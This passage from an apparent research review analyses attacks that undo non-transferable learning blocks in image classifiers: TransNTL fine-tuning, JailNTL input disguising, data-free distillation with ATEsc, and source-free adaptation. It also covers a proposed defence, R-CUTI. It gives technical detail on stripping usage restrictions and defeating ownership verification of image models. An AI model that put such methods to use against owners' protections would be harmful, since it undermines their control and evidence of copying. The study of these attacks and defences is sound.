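The table gives permitted accuracy, then blocked accuracy, for models with a natural blocked domain, and the last column gives the recovered fraction. The attacker had 10% of the permitted data. In the two rows for digit datasets, the blocked accuracy appears to be an average over the three other digit datasets.

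| Permitted to blocked | Supervised reference | Model | Before | After TransNTL | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to other digits | 99.1 / 47.5 | NTL | 98.7 / 12.2 | 97.9 / 37.6 | 72% |
| | | CUTI-domain | 99.3 / 8.7 | 99.0 / 48.4 | 102% |
| SVHN to other digits | 91.1 / 54.7 | NTL | 85.2 / 10.6 | 84.8 / 48.2 | 85% |
| | | CUTI-domain | 89.8 / 10.9 | 87.9 / 55.3 | 101% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 86.6 / 68.5 | NTL | 84.1 / 10.1 | 82.5 / 49.7 | 68% |
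| | | CUTI-domain | 84.3 / 9.9 | 80.2 / 62.3 | 89% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 91.0 / 62.4 | NTL | 83.9 / 11.1 | 83.4 / 60.3 | 96% |
| | | CUTI-domain | 88.1 / 10.2 | 85.1 / 65.2 | 105% |
| VisDA renderings to photographs | 95.2 / 34.0 | NTL | 94.0 / 5.5 | 89.4 / 22.5 | 60% |
| | | CUTI-domain | 93.3 / 10.3 | 91.0 / 31.2 | 88% |

The attack worked on all ten models and lowered accuracy on the permitted domain by 0.3 to 4.6 points, so an attacker gets nearly a single model that works on both domains. The six older removal methods were far less consistent, although NAD and FT-SAM succeeded in isolated cases. In the benchmark that accompanies their 2025 survey, Hong and colleagues found that all five blocking methods they tested were fragile against TransNTL.

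TransNTL restored more performance in CUTI-domain models than in NTL models on every domain pair. One possible reason is that NTL pushes apart the internal features for the two domains, while a 2025 survey by Hong and colleagues classifies CUTI-domain as working only on the outputs. If the features for blocked pictures stay closer to those for permitted ones, the attack has less to repair. This would fit Wang and colleagues' reason for adding the feature term to the NTL objective, but neither group has isolated that term's effect.

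In three rows, the attacked model beats the supervised reference by at most 2.8 points, which could be due to chance, but the excess was much larger with another network. Hong and colleagues also attacked CUTI-domain models built on other architectures, on which they could not get NTL to work. The table again shows accuracy on the permitted and blocked domains.

| Domains and network | Supervised reference | CUTI-domain before | After TransNTL |
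|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10, VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 87.1 / 65.1 | 87.6 / 14.5 | 85.3 / 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10, ResNet-34 | 82.8 / 60.3 | 82.4 / 10.1 | 80.7 / 60.3 |
| VisDA, VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 95.4 / 17.0 | 96.5 / 10.6 | 92.1 / 28.9 |
| VisDA, ResNet-50 | 94.2 / 21.5 | 89.4 / 9.6 | 89.2 / 23.6 |

On VisDA with VGG-19 and batch normalisation, the attacked model scored 28.9% and the normal network scored 17.0%, a gap too large to dismiss as measurement noise. Training on noisy and blurred copies is a standard way to help an image classifier handle unfamiliar images, so the attack probably adds some robustness that the normal network never had. A normal network given the same fine-tuning on perturbed images would be a fairer ceiling, but Hong and colleagues report no such control. The recovered fractions for TransNTL may therefore include some improvement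 beyond restoring what the block removed.

The attack weakens gradually with less data. With 5% of the permitted data, about 400 images, TransNTL raised the CUTI-domain model's accuracy on STL-10 to 60.2% and the NTL model's to 41.5%, compared with 62.3% and 49.7% at 10%. Accuracy on the permitted domain fell more, to 77.2% and 80.1%. Even with 1% of the data, the attack recovered some accuracy on the blocked domain.

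An attacker with no blocked pictures also can't measure blocked accuracy, and so can't use it to tune the settings, though this matters less than it might. Hong and colleagues varied $\lambda_{sd}$ from 0.001 to 1 and $\rho$ from 0.01 to 2, and on VisDA the results hardly depended on either. On CIFAR-10 to STL-10, a very small $\lambda_{sd}$ limited the recovery and a very large $\rho$ slightly lowered permitted accuracy. Perturbations that were too strong also limited the recovery, particularly for NTL. The attacker can still look for signs that the attack worked in the model's answers on perturbed pictures. After a successful attack, the model spreads these answers over many classes and is less confident about them than about its answers on clean pictures, as a normal network would be.

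### Which part of the attack does the work

An ablation removes parts of a method to see how much each contributes. Hong and colleagues tested three versions: fine-tuning alone, fine-tuning with self-distillation, and the full attack, which adds sharpness-aware minimisation. The table gives accuracy on the permitted domain, then on the blocked domain.

| Model | No attack | Fine-tuning alone | With self-distillation | Full attack |
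|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL, CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 84.1 / 10.1 | 84.6 / 10.1 | 82.6 / 44.8 | 82.5 / 49.7 |
| CUTI-domain, CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 84.3 / 9.9 | 84.6 / 9.9 | 79.7 / 59.3 | 80.2 / 62.3 |
| NTL, VisDA | 94.0 / 5.5 | 93.2 / 5.6 | 87.3 / 16.9 | 89.4 / 22.5 |
| CUTI-domain, VisDA | 93.3 / 10.3 | 93.1 / 10.3 | 90.6 / 28.3 | 91.0 / 31.2 |

Self-distillation provides between 67% and 94% of the total gain in blocked accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimisation adds 3 to 6 points and, on VisDA, restores about 2 points of the NTL model's permitted accuracy. If a sharp minimum on permitted data were the main cause of the failure, flattening it should recover much of the blocked accuracy without any perturbed pictures. FT-SAM, which does roughly that, reached only 14.7% blocked accuracy on CIFAR-10 to STL-10, compared with 44.8% for self-distillation without flattening. FT-SAM comes from a separate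 implementation, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the perturbed pictures matter far more than the shape of the loss.

The ablation omits an easy comparison with ordinary data augmentation, which trains on noisy copies of the clean pictures with their correct labels. Augmentation might work about as well, because the attacker has those labels and the blocked model already classifies the clean pictures almost perfectly, so the self-distillation target is nearly the same as the label. The ablation also doesn't test a random perturbation in place of the worst one. If the simpler versions work, restoring a blocked model takes no special method, and a customer who fine-tuned it on permitted data with routine augmentation could undo part of the block by accident.

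### Secret patterns and stamped pictures

Hong and colleagues report in their abstract that TransNTL improves performance on the blocked domain by up to 72%. This is a gain of 71.7 percentage points in ownership verification, where the blocked images are permitted images with a faint pattern added. The largest gain on a natural blocked domain is 55.0 points, for a model trained with CUTI-domain, with STL-10 permitted and CIFAR-10 blocked.

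The pattern case allows a larger gain because a normal network scores 94.0% on patterned VisDA renderings but only 34.0% on VisDA photographs, so no attack on the photographs could be expected to gain much more than 30 points. Noise and speckle also come closer to imitating the pattern than to imitating a photograph, because the pattern is a small, regular change to the pixels of a permitted picture.

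| Ownership verification, clean / patterned | Supervised reference | Model | Before | After TransNTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 / 61.5 | NTL | 81.2 / 9.5 | 77.3 / 38.3 |
| | | CUTI-domain | 86.2 / 10.5 | 82.6 / 54.0 |
| VisDA renderings | 95.2 / 94.0 | NTL | 94.3 / 16.3 | 91.3 / 85.3 |
| | | CUTI-domain | 95.1 / 17.6 | 90.3 / 89.3 |

The attack shrank the gap between the two accuracies from 77.5 points to 1.0 in the CUTI-domain model on VisDA. A normal network has a gap of 1.2, so the owner can no longer use the gap as evidence of copying. On CIFAR-10, the CUTI-domain model ended with a gap of 28.6 points, against 25.1 for a normal network, and that difference would be unlikely to convince a court. The NTL model's gap on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.7 points to 39.0, which an owner might still be able to use as evidence.

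The attack also succeeded against applicability authorization, where the permitted pictures carry the stamp, but less completely.

| Applicability authorization, stamped / blocked | Supervised reference | Model | Before | After TransNTL | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.7 / 71.9 | NTL | 80.7 / 30.4 | 80.3 / 42.0 | 28% |
| | | CUTI-domain | 80.3 / 37.2 | 77.6 / 63.4 | 76% |
| VisDA renderings | 95.7 / 55.1 | NTL | 93.9 / 17.1 | 88.4 / 45.8 | 76% |
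| | | CUTI-domain | 94.0 / 20.0 | 89.1 / 47.8 | 79% |

Before any attack, the two CIFAR-10 models already scored 30.4% and 37.2% on data they should have failed on. With 10% of the permitted data, TransNTL recovered 28% from the NTL model on CIFAR-10, a smaller fraction than from any other ordinary NTL or CUTI-domain model in the paper. Hong and colleagues don't explain why. One might expect the attack to recover more here, because the training for this use already includes altered copies of permitted pictures as blocked examples.

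### R-CUTI, the proposed repair

If an attacker can repair a model's answers on noisy pictures after training, the owner can do so first. Hong and colleagues take the self-distillation loss from their attack, compute it on the owner's full permitted training set $D_s$, and add it to the blocking objective:

$$L_{RobustNTL} = L_{NTL} + \lambda_{df}\, \max_{p\in P}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_s}\big[L_{kl}(f_\theta(p(x)),\, f_\theta(x))\big]$$

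Here $L_{NTL}$ is the blocking objective and $\lambda_{df}$ is the weight of the defence. The resulting model should behave normally on perturbed permitted pictures and still fail on blocked ones. Hong and colleagues applied this to CUTI-domain, the more vulnerable of the two methods, and named the result R-CUTI. Their plots show that, before an attack, R-CUTI still gives blocked pictures one class with high confidence, while its outputs on noisy permitted pictures resemble those of a normal network. The internal features of noisy permitted pictures overlap with those of blocked pictures in the original CUTI-domain model but not in R-CUTI.

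| Model | Before | After TransNTL |
|---|---|---|
| CUTI-domain, CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 84.3 / 9.9 | 80.2 / 62.3 |
| R-CUTI, CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 83.6 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 10.0 |
| CUTI-domain, VisDA | 93.3 / 10.3 | 91.0 / 31.2 |
| R-CUTI, VisDA | 95.4 / 7.0 | 92.7 / 23.6 |

On CIFAR-10 to STL-10 the repair held completely, with blocked accuracy at 10.0% before and after the attack. On VisDA the attack raised blocked accuracy from 7.0% to 23.6%, a recovered fraction of 61%. That is lower than the 88% for the original CUTI-domain model but about the same as the 60% for an ordinary NTL model on the same data. Hong and colleagues call R-CUTI's gain significantly lower than the original's, which is fair for CIFAR-10 to STL-10. On VisDA the gains were 16.6 points for R-CUTI and 20.9 for the original, and the repair hardly counts as a defence there.

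R-CUTI succeeds on CIFAR-10 because it removes the errors that TransNTL learns from. If the model already classifies noisy, speckled and blurred pictures correctly, the self-distillation loss starts near zero, so the attack has little to correct and becomes something like FT-SAM. Other alterations might still produce errors.

The repair also conflicts with some uses of NTL. It trains the model to work on altered copies of permitted pictures, but source-only blocking and applicability authorization train the model to fail on such copies. Ownership verification has a similar problem because its patterned pictures are slightly altered permitted pictures. The owner would have to train the model to answer correctly under random noise and wrongly under a faint regular pattern, which may be possible but is a finer distinction than separating renderings from photographs. Hong and colleagues tested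 R-CUTI only where the blocked domain was a natural one that the owner already had.

R-CUTI seems not to have been tested in published work against perturbations that the owner didn't train on. Hong and colleagues attacked it only with TransNTL, whose perturbations come from the same collection as those in the defence, and the 2025 benchmark by Hong and colleagues leaves it out. R-CUTI might survive other alterations, since robustness to noise sometimes carries over to them. But an attacker could try changes of colour, motion blur, or the adversarial noise that Hong and colleagues list among their possible perturbations and leave out of their main experiments. Without any pictures from the blocked domain, an attacker with the weights could apply dozens of alterations to 800 permitted pictures and look for any that make the model put most of the pictures in one class.

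## Can the block be avoided without changing the model's weights?

TransNTL and the older removal methods all retrain the blocked model, so an owner can prevent them by keeping the weights private and selling access through an online service. JailNTL, the black-box attack by Xiang and colleagues, gets around this by changing the pictures instead of the model. It uses a separate network to redraw each blocked picture in the style of the permitted domain, then sends the result to the protected model. With CIFAR-10 permitted and STL-10 blocked, a sharp STL-10 photograph of a cat should come out looking like an enlarged CIFAR-10 cat, which the model can classify.

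### How JailNTL disguises a picture

The attacker trains a disguising network $f_d$ against a discriminator $f_c$, a second network that estimates the probability that a picture really comes from the permitted domain. Their shared objective is

$$L_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_{x_a}\big[\log f_c(x_a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x_u}\big[\log\big(1 - f_c(f_d(x_u))\big)\big]$$

where $x_a$ is a permitted picture and $x_u$ a blocked one. Training the discriminator raises this number, and training the disguising network lowers it. If the discriminator assigns 0.9 to permitted pictures and 0.1 to disguised ones, the objective is about −0.21. If the disguise becomes so good that the discriminator assigns 0.5 to everything, the objective falls to −1.39.

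The discriminator checks only whether a picture looks permitted, so a network that turned every STL-10 photograph into the same convincing CIFAR-10 ship would satisfy it. JailNTL therefore adds a network $\hat f_d$ that maps disguised pictures back to the blocked style, and penalises any difference from the original, pixel by pixel:

$$L_{cs} = \mathbb{E}_{x_u}\big[\,\|\hat f_d(f_d(x_u)) - x_u\|_1\big]$$

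If the disguise turned cats into ships, $\hat f_d$ could not recover the cats. JailNTL also runs the loop in the opposite direction. $\hat f_d$ gives permitted pictures the blocked style, a second discriminator compares them with real blocked pictures, and $f_d$ turns them back. The sum of the four losses is

$$L = L_{adv} + L_{adv}^{r} + \lambda_{cs}\,(L_{cs} + L_{cs}^{r})$$

where the superscript $r$ marks the losses for the reverse direction and $\lambda_{cs}$ sets the weight of the two reconstruction losses.

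The attack works much better when it includes the reverse direction. When Xiang and colleagues attacked a CUTI-domain model with STL-10 permitted and CIFAR-10 blocked, accuracy on the blocked pictures was 10.0% with the forward mapping alone, 11.3% after adding the reconstruction penalty, and 43.5% with both directions. One likely reason is that the reverse loop gives $f_d$ examples with a known right answer. When $f_d$ restores a permitted picture that $\hat f_d$ has altered, the attacker can compare the result with the original.

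### Using the model's answers as a guide

JailNTL adds two losses that, unlike those so far, involve the protected model. They are based on how blocked models' confidence and spread of predicted classes differ between the two domains. Both use entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread.

For one picture, the entropy of the model's softmax output is $E_{cf} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. Probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% give 0.83 nats, and complete certainty gives 0. The confidence loss is the average absolute difference between the entropies of permitted pictures and disguised ones, so it is lowest when the disguises make the model as confident as it is on permitted pictures.

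The class balance loss applies the same formula to the predicted labels of a whole batch. If $P(i)$ is the share of pictures that the model assigns to class $i$, the entropy is $E_{ba} = -\sum_i P(i)\ln P(i)$. With ten classes, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if the model predicts them equally often. It is 1.79 if half of the pictures get one class and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, and 0 if every picture gets the same class, as often happens on a blocked domain. The loss is the absolute difference between the entropy for disguised pictures and the entropy for permitted ones. Xiang and colleagues trained with batches of five pictures, which can cover at most five classes, so the entropy could not exceed 1.61 and would vary a lot by chance.

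To train $f_d$ on these losses, the attacker has to know how they change when the pixels change. With the weights, this would be an ordinary gradient calculation. JailNTL estimates it from outputs instead, using finite differences. In its common form, this method sends the model a picture $x$ and a copy moved a small distance $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u$, and estimates the gradient as

$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac{L(x+\epsilon u) - L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u$$

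If the loss is 0.80 for the picture and 0.79 for the copy, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the slope in that direction is −1, so moving further that way should lower the loss further. Random directions save queries, since a 64-by-64 colour picture has 12,288 values and testing each one would take 12,288 extra queries. The attacker owns $f_d$, so they can then apply the estimate to it by ordinary backpropagation.

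Xiang and colleagues report no query count, although a service may charge for queries or watch for unusual numbers of them. The class balance loss is also hard to estimate this way because it counts whole pictures. A tiny change to a picture seldom changes its predicted class, so many of the estimates should be zero.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs the model's logits, about 80 permitted pictures (1% of the data) and unlabelled pictures from the blocked domain. The training losses use no labels, even for the permitted pictures. Xiang and colleagues argue that a paying customer would have the pictures and access to the model, and that a thief could get both from a customer.

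The attacker needs a collection of blocked pictures to train the disguising network, and has to train it again for each new blocked domain. The training pictures can be the same ones the attacker wants to classify.

The logits matter less, because if the service returns only the predicted label, the attacker can drop the confidence loss and keep the class balance loss, which uses only labels. The class balance loss assumes that both domains contain the classes in roughly equal numbers, so an attacker whose pictures are mostly of dogs would do better without it.

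### JailNTL and TransNTL with 1% of the permitted data

Xiang and colleagues compared JailNTL with TransNTL, giving both attacks 1% of the permitted data. The table shows permitted accuracy, then blocked accuracy, and the fraction each attack recovered. The fractions are approximate because they use supervised references from Hong and colleagues, as Xiang and colleagues give none.

| Permitted to blocked | Model | No attack | TransNTL | JailNTL | Recovered, TransNTL | Recovered, JailNTL |
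|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | NTL | 85.6 / 9.8 | 79.8 / 27.2 | 81.2 / 61.4 | 30% | 88% |
| | CUTI-domain | 85.8 / 9.0 | 75.7 / 60.3 | 82.5 / 64.7 | 86% | 94% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | NTL | 84.5 / 11.0 | 74.8 / 37.7 | 83.7 / 39.8 | 52% | 56% |
| | CUTI-domain | 88.3 / 9.9 | 79.4 / 55.9 | 85.6 / 43.5 | 88% | 64% |
| VisDA renderings to photographs | NTL | 93.0 / 6.7 | 74.9 / 11.1 | 91.5 / 21.7 | 16% | 55% |
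| | CUTI-domain | 94.7 / 10.0 | 86.1 / 33.5 | 93.6 / 25.4 | 98% | 64% |

FTAL and RTAL, the plain fine-tuning methods, gained at most 3.3 points on any of the six models.

JailNTL performs about as well as existing white-box attacks without needing the model's weights, which is a notable result. The abstract describes it as far better than those attacks, but this is true of only one of the six models tested, the NTL model with CIFAR-10 permitted, where JailNTL led by 34.2 points. JailNTL also did better on the other two NTL models and one CUTI-domain model, but TransNTL beat it by 12.4 and 8.1 points on the remaining two CUTI-domain models. JailNTL's average lead over all six models is 5.1 points. Without the 34.2-point case, TransNTL leads by 0.7 points on average.

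The two attackers also had different data. JailNTL trained on unlabelled blocked pictures, which TransNTL lacked, while TransNTL used the labels on the permitted pictures. TransNTL also had only a tenth of the data it had in Hong and colleagues' tests. In those tests it passed 60% on separately trained models that block CIFAR-10, well above JailNTL's results here.

JailNTL lowered accuracy on the permitted domain by only 0.8 to 4.4 points, compared with 5.8 to 18.1 for TransNTL. Xiang and colleagues disguised both permitted and blocked test pictures because they assumed that the attacker couldn't tell them apart. An attacker who can tell them apart can avoid even JailNTL's small loss in accuracy by sending permitted pictures as they are, because the model itself hasn't changed.

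JailNTL works with few permitted pictures. When Xiang and colleagues used 0.5% of the data, or about 40 pictures, its accuracy on blocked data fell by at most 6.8 points, and on one model it rose slightly. It still led on the same four models and trailed on the same two. The results vary more with the type of network. With CIFAR-10 permitted, JailNTL reached between 49.2% and 68.2% on STL-10 across four network types and both blocking methods. On VisDA photographs, it reached only 14.3% to 25.4%. Xiang and colleagues' abstract gives the largest gain as 54.3 points in one copy and 55.7 in another.

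The direction of the disguise matters too. Disguising an STL-10 photograph as CIFAR-10 mostly means removing detail, while disguising a CIFAR-10 picture as STL-10 requires the network to add detail that the picture never had. Xiang and colleagues say this is why results are weaker when CIFAR-10 is blocked, and they attribute the poor VisDA results to the larger gap between renderings and photographs.

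This suggests a much simpler attack, which is to shrink an STL-10 picture to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarge it again to 64 by 64. That would remove much of the detail that distinguishes it from CIFAR-10, without any training or permitted pictures. Xiang and colleagues don't compare JailNTL with this, so it is unclear how much of their best result depends on a trained network.

### Most of the gain comes from the disguise itself

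Xiang and colleagues also ran the attack without the two losses that depend on the model, and with only one of them at a time. The table gives blocked accuracy.

| Model | No attack | Disguise alone | With confidence loss | With class balance loss | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL, CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 9.8 | 59.6 | 61.1 | 59.6 | 61.4 |
| CUTI-domain, CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 9.0 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 |
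| NTL, STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 11.0 | 32.3 | 36.2 | 34.5 | 39.8 |
| CUTI-domain, STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 9.9 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 41.3 | 43.5 |

With STL-10 blocked, the disguise alone provides 97% and 99% of the gain, and the class balance loss adds nothing. With CIFAR-10 blocked, the disguise alone provides 74% and 81% of it, and the two losses together add 6 to 8 points.

An attacker can therefore train a fairly good disguise without querying the protected model. The owner couldn't stop this version of the attack by limiting queries, hiding the logits or looking for suspicious traffic during training. The same disguise would presumably also work on any other model with the same permitted domain, although Xiang and colleagues don't test that.

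The attack doesn't change the model's weights, yet the model classifies 61.4% of STL-10 pictures correctly once they look like CIFAR-10 pictures. The model therefore kept its ability to recognise a cat or a truck in a blocked picture after non-transferable training, and the block depended on the picture's style. In plots of the network's internal features, disguised pictures lie among the permitted ones and well away from the undisguised blocked ones.

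This makes the attack hard to defend against in principle. If a disguised picture were indistinguishable from a permitted one, a model could not refuse it without also refusing permitted pictures. A defence therefore depends on the disguise being imperfect, as it clearly is for VisDA.

### Combining the disguise with fine-tuning

An attacker with the weights can combine the two methods. Xiang and colleagues added disguised pictures to TransNTL as extra unlabelled data for its self-distillation loss. They tested this on two NTL models with 1% of the permitted data. Blocked accuracy rose from 27.2% with TransNTL alone to 30.5% on STL-10, and from 37.7% to 44.1% on CIFAR-10.

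They present this as evidence that JailNTL strengthens white-box attacks. But JailNTL alone, which disguises the images and leaves the weights unchanged, did much better than the combination on the same STL-10 model, with 61.4%. The combination beat both of its parts only when CIFAR-10 was blocked, reaching 44.1% against 39.8% for JailNTL alone.

The combination may do poorly because the fine-tuning never uses the original blocked pictures. The model classifies about 61% of disguised STL-10 pictures correctly, so the attacker could use its answer for each one as the training target for the undisguised picture. That would teach the model to classify blocked pictures without the disguise. Xiang and colleagues don't try this.

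### Copying the model into a new one

An attacker can also leave the protected weights unchanged and train a separate network, the student, to imitate the protected model, the teacher. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a paper on model stealing, distinguishes this kind of distillation from theft through an online service. Distillation usually assumes access to the teacher's weights and original training data, while a thief using the service sees only outputs.

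*When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* studies the copying of blocked models, starting with ordinary distillation as a reference. The teacher was an NTL model with CIFAR-10 permitted and STL-10 blocked, and it scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 and 10.4% on STL-10. A student trained on the teacher's answers to CIFAR-10 pictures alone scored 80.4% on CIFAR-10 and 58.1% on STL-10. When the training also included STL-10 pictures, the student copied the block too and scored 10.5% on STL-10.

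So a customer with enough permitted pictures can train an unblocked copy without any special method. Fine-tuning on those pictures fails because it starts from weights that already contain the block, whereas a student starts without it and the teacher's answers on permitted pictures contain no trace of it. But anyone with labelled permitted pictures could also train a normal network on the labels, and the researchers report no such baseline. Copying the teacher is mainly useful to an attacker who has no labels, or no pictures at all.

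### Why the block interferes with copying without data

In data-free distillation, a generator network makes synthetic pictures from random noise and the student learns from the teacher's answers to them. The generator $G$ and the student $S$ train in turn:

$$\min_{S}\;\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{n}\big[D_{KL}\big(S(G(n)),\, f(G(n))\big)\big]$$

Here $n$ is random noise, $f$ is the teacher and $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence. Training pushes the generator towards pictures on which the student and the teacher disagree, because the student has most to learn from them. Most recent methods also use the teacher's batch normalisation layers, which store the average and spread of their inputs during training. An additional loss trains the generator to make pictures that produce similar statistics, so that they resemble the training data.

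With an ordinary teacher, this produces pictures that look like the permitted domain, but with an NTL teacher both parts of the method lead towards the blocked domain. The owner trained the teacher on batches that were half permitted and half blocked, so the stored statistics describe a mixture of the two. Once the student has learned to classify permitted pictures, it also tends to give sensible answers to blocked ones, whereas the teacher puts all of those in one class. The search for disagreement therefore leads the generator to make more blocked pictures. The student then learns the teacher's wrong answers, which conflict with what it is learning about permitted pictures.

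When CIFAR-10 was the permitted domain and the blocked domain contained digits, the synthetic pictures mixed features of objects and digits. The results of removing the batch normalisation loss also support the explanation. With the distillation method NAYER, removing it raised the student's accuracy on STL-10 from 10.4% to 29.3%, but lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 40.8% because the pictures were worse.

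The combination of two terms in the NTL objective seems to hinder copying, at least in small experiments with points on a plane. One term separates the outputs and the other separates the features. For networks without batch normalisation, students of a full NTL teacher did no better than guessing on the permitted domain. Students scored above 99% when the researchers removed either term, and 99.7% when the teacher had learned only to put the blocked domain in one class.

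An owner might welcome this effect, since it makes the model harder to steal. Ma, Chen and colleagues pursued that goal directly in *Undistillable* (2021) with a "nasty teacher", a network trained to stay accurate while its output probabilities differ as much as possible from a normal network's. On CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, their nasty teacher scored 77.4%, the same as a normal one. A small student network scored 71.2% when trained on labels alone, 74.2% with the normal teacher and 64.5% with the nasty one, so copying the nasty teacher was worse than having no teacher. NTL produces a comparable effect as a by-product, even though its answers on permitted data are normal.

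### Sorting the synthetic pictures

ATEsc (Adversarial Trap Escaping), the method that the data-free study proposes, separates the useful synthetic pictures from the misleading ones. It relies on the NTL teacher's answers being much more stable on blocked pictures than on permitted ones. Each round of training runs as follows:

1. The generator makes a batch of synthetic pictures, and the teacher labels them.
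2. For each picture, PGD searches for a small change to the pixels that changes the teacher's label.
3. If the label changes, the picture is fragile. ATEsc treats it as similar to permitted data and trains the student to match the teacher's answer.
4. If the label stays the same, the picture is robust. ATEsc treats it as similar to blocked data and trains the student to give an answer different from the teacher's.

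The student's loss combines the last two steps:

$$L_{ATEsc} = L_{ckd} - \min(1,\; \lambda\, L_{forget})$$

$L_{ckd}$ is the divergence between student and teacher on fragile pictures, and $L_{forget}$ is the divergence on robust ones. The minus sign and the cap work as they do in the NTL objective, except that here they push the student away from the block.

The researchers added ATEsc to three existing data-free distillation methods, DFQ, CMI and NAYER. The table gives the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10, then on STL-10.

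| Teacher and student networks | Method | Ordinary data-free distillation | Sorting only | Full ATEsc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 (92.7 / 10.6) to VGG-11 | DFQ | 42.7 / 10.4 | 63.0 / 10.4 | 62.3 / 31.5 |
| | CMI | 9.9 / 11.2 | 53.6 / 38.3 | 58.6 / 32.5 |
| | NAYER | 10.6 / 10.4 | 62.7 / 23.7 | 69.7 / 42.3 |
| ResNet-34 (90.8 / 10.4) to ResNet-18 | DFQ | 52.5 / 11.8 | 68.0 / 22.5 | 66.2 / 51.6 |
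| | CMI | 37.7 / 11.0 | 49.8 / 33.9 | 44.7 / 32.9 |
| | NAYER | 48.7 / 10.4 | 64.4 / 40.2 | 52.7 / 39.2 |

Without sorting, the students were poor on CIFAR-10 and useless on STL-10. Full ATEsc raised their STL-10 accuracy to between 31.5% and 51.6%. This came from ordinary generalisation, because a student that learns mostly from pictures similar to the permitted ones doesn't learn the block. The best student's accuracy on STL-10 is 78% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same ratio as the normally trained network in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

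But all the students lost a lot of accuracy on the permitted domain. With full ATEsc, they scored 23 to 46 points below their teachers on CIFAR-10. The original model with disguised inputs is far better on both domains, so this kind of copying makes sense mainly for an attacker with no images. Students lose less accuracy when the permitted domain is easy. When SVHN (house numbers) was permitted and MNIST-M was blocked, five of the six ATEsc students stayed within 18 points of their teachers on SVHN, and all six scored between 12.9% and 40.0% on MNIST-M.

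The forgetting step is less reliable than the sorting. It raised blocked accuracy in eight of the twelve combinations of data, network and method, and lowered it in the other four. In one SVHN case, it also cut the student's permitted accuracy from 89.8% to 58.7%. An owner could also try to defeat the sorting by training the model to resist small pixel changes on permitted pictures, so that these no longer look fragile. The researchers don't test such a teacher.

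Evidence of ownership can survive copying. The same study trained NTL teachers to put CIFAR-10 pictures with an added trigger pattern into an assigned class, as evidence of ownership. Ordinary data-free students of the ResNet-34 teachers scored only 46% to 71% on clean pictures, but still put at least 99.9% of the patterned ones into the assigned class. With full ATEsc, that share fell to between 10% and 66%, so the owner could still identify some students as copies, but probably not others.

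The data-free attack needs no images, but it does need the weights, because the generator trains on the teacher's gradients and stored statistics, and the PGD search also uses gradients. An attacker who saw only outputs could try to estimate the gradients as JailNTL does, but 200 epochs of training would take many queries, and the attacker still couldn't get the stored statistics.

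## Can unlabelled data from the blocked domain restore performance?

JailNTL used unlabelled blocked pictures to train a network that redraws them in the permitted style. An attacker who holds the weights can instead use the pictures to retrain the blocked model itself, through source-free domain adaptation (SFDA). SFDA was developed for ordinary engineering uses. For example, a hospital that receives a diagnostic model from another hospital may have plenty of its own scans but no labels for them, and no right to see the scans the model was trained on. SFDA adjusts the model to the new scans without those labels or the original scans.

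Adapting a model with unlabelled data often works well. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, trained a network on VisDA's renderings and then adapted it to the dataset's 55,000 photographs without using their labels. Its accuracy on the photographs, averaged over the twelve classes, rose from 46.6% to 82.9%.

When SFDA is used as an attack, the new domain is the blocked one. The attacker needs the weights and some unlabelled blocked pictures, but no permitted pictures. Hong and colleagues call this more realistic than an attacker with labelled blocked pictures. However, the model starts out much less accurate than in ordinary SFDA. The VisDA network classified 46.6% of the photographs correctly before adaptation, while a blocked model does about as well as guessing. SFDA methods learn from the model's own predictions, and a blocked model's predictions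 are nearly all wrong.

### How SHOT adapts a model without labels

SHOT (source hypothesis transfer), a method by Liang and colleagues, splits the network into a feature extractor $g$, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a classifier $h$, the last layer, which turns those numbers into logits. SHOT freezes the classifier and trains only the feature extractor.

The frozen classifier substitutes for the missing permitted data because its weights encode which region of feature space belongs to each class. SHOT's training moves the features of the new pictures into those regions. This directly counteracts the part of NTL that pushes the features of blocked pictures away from those of permitted ones.

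Two of SHOT's three loss terms look only at the network's probabilities. Write $p_k(x)$ for the probability that the network gives class $k$ on picture $x$, and $\bar p_k$ for the average of that probability over all the pictures:

$$L_{ent} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_k p_k(x)\ln p_k(x), \qquad L_{div} = \sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k$$

The entropy term $L_{ent}$ is lowest when the network makes a confident prediction for every picture. The diversity term $L_{div}$ is lowest when the network predicts all classes equally often. JailNTL's confidence and class balance losses measure much the same things, but JailNTL adjusts the pictures, while SHOT adjusts the weights.

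Using the entropy term without the diversity term can reduce accuracy, because the easiest way to make the network's predictions more certain is to strengthen the ones it already makes, right or wrong. On Office-Home, a set of images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles, the entropy term alone lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 55.5%. Adding the diversity term raised it to 70.5%.

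The two terms still don't tell the network which class is which. A network that called every cat a dog and every dog a cat with complete certainty would satisfy them perfectly. SHOT's third term therefore trains on pseudo-labels, which are labels that the method works out for itself. It first computes a centroid for each class, an average of the pictures' features weighted by the probability of that class:

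$$c_k = \frac{\sum_x p_k(x)\,g(x)}{\sum_x p_k(x)}$$

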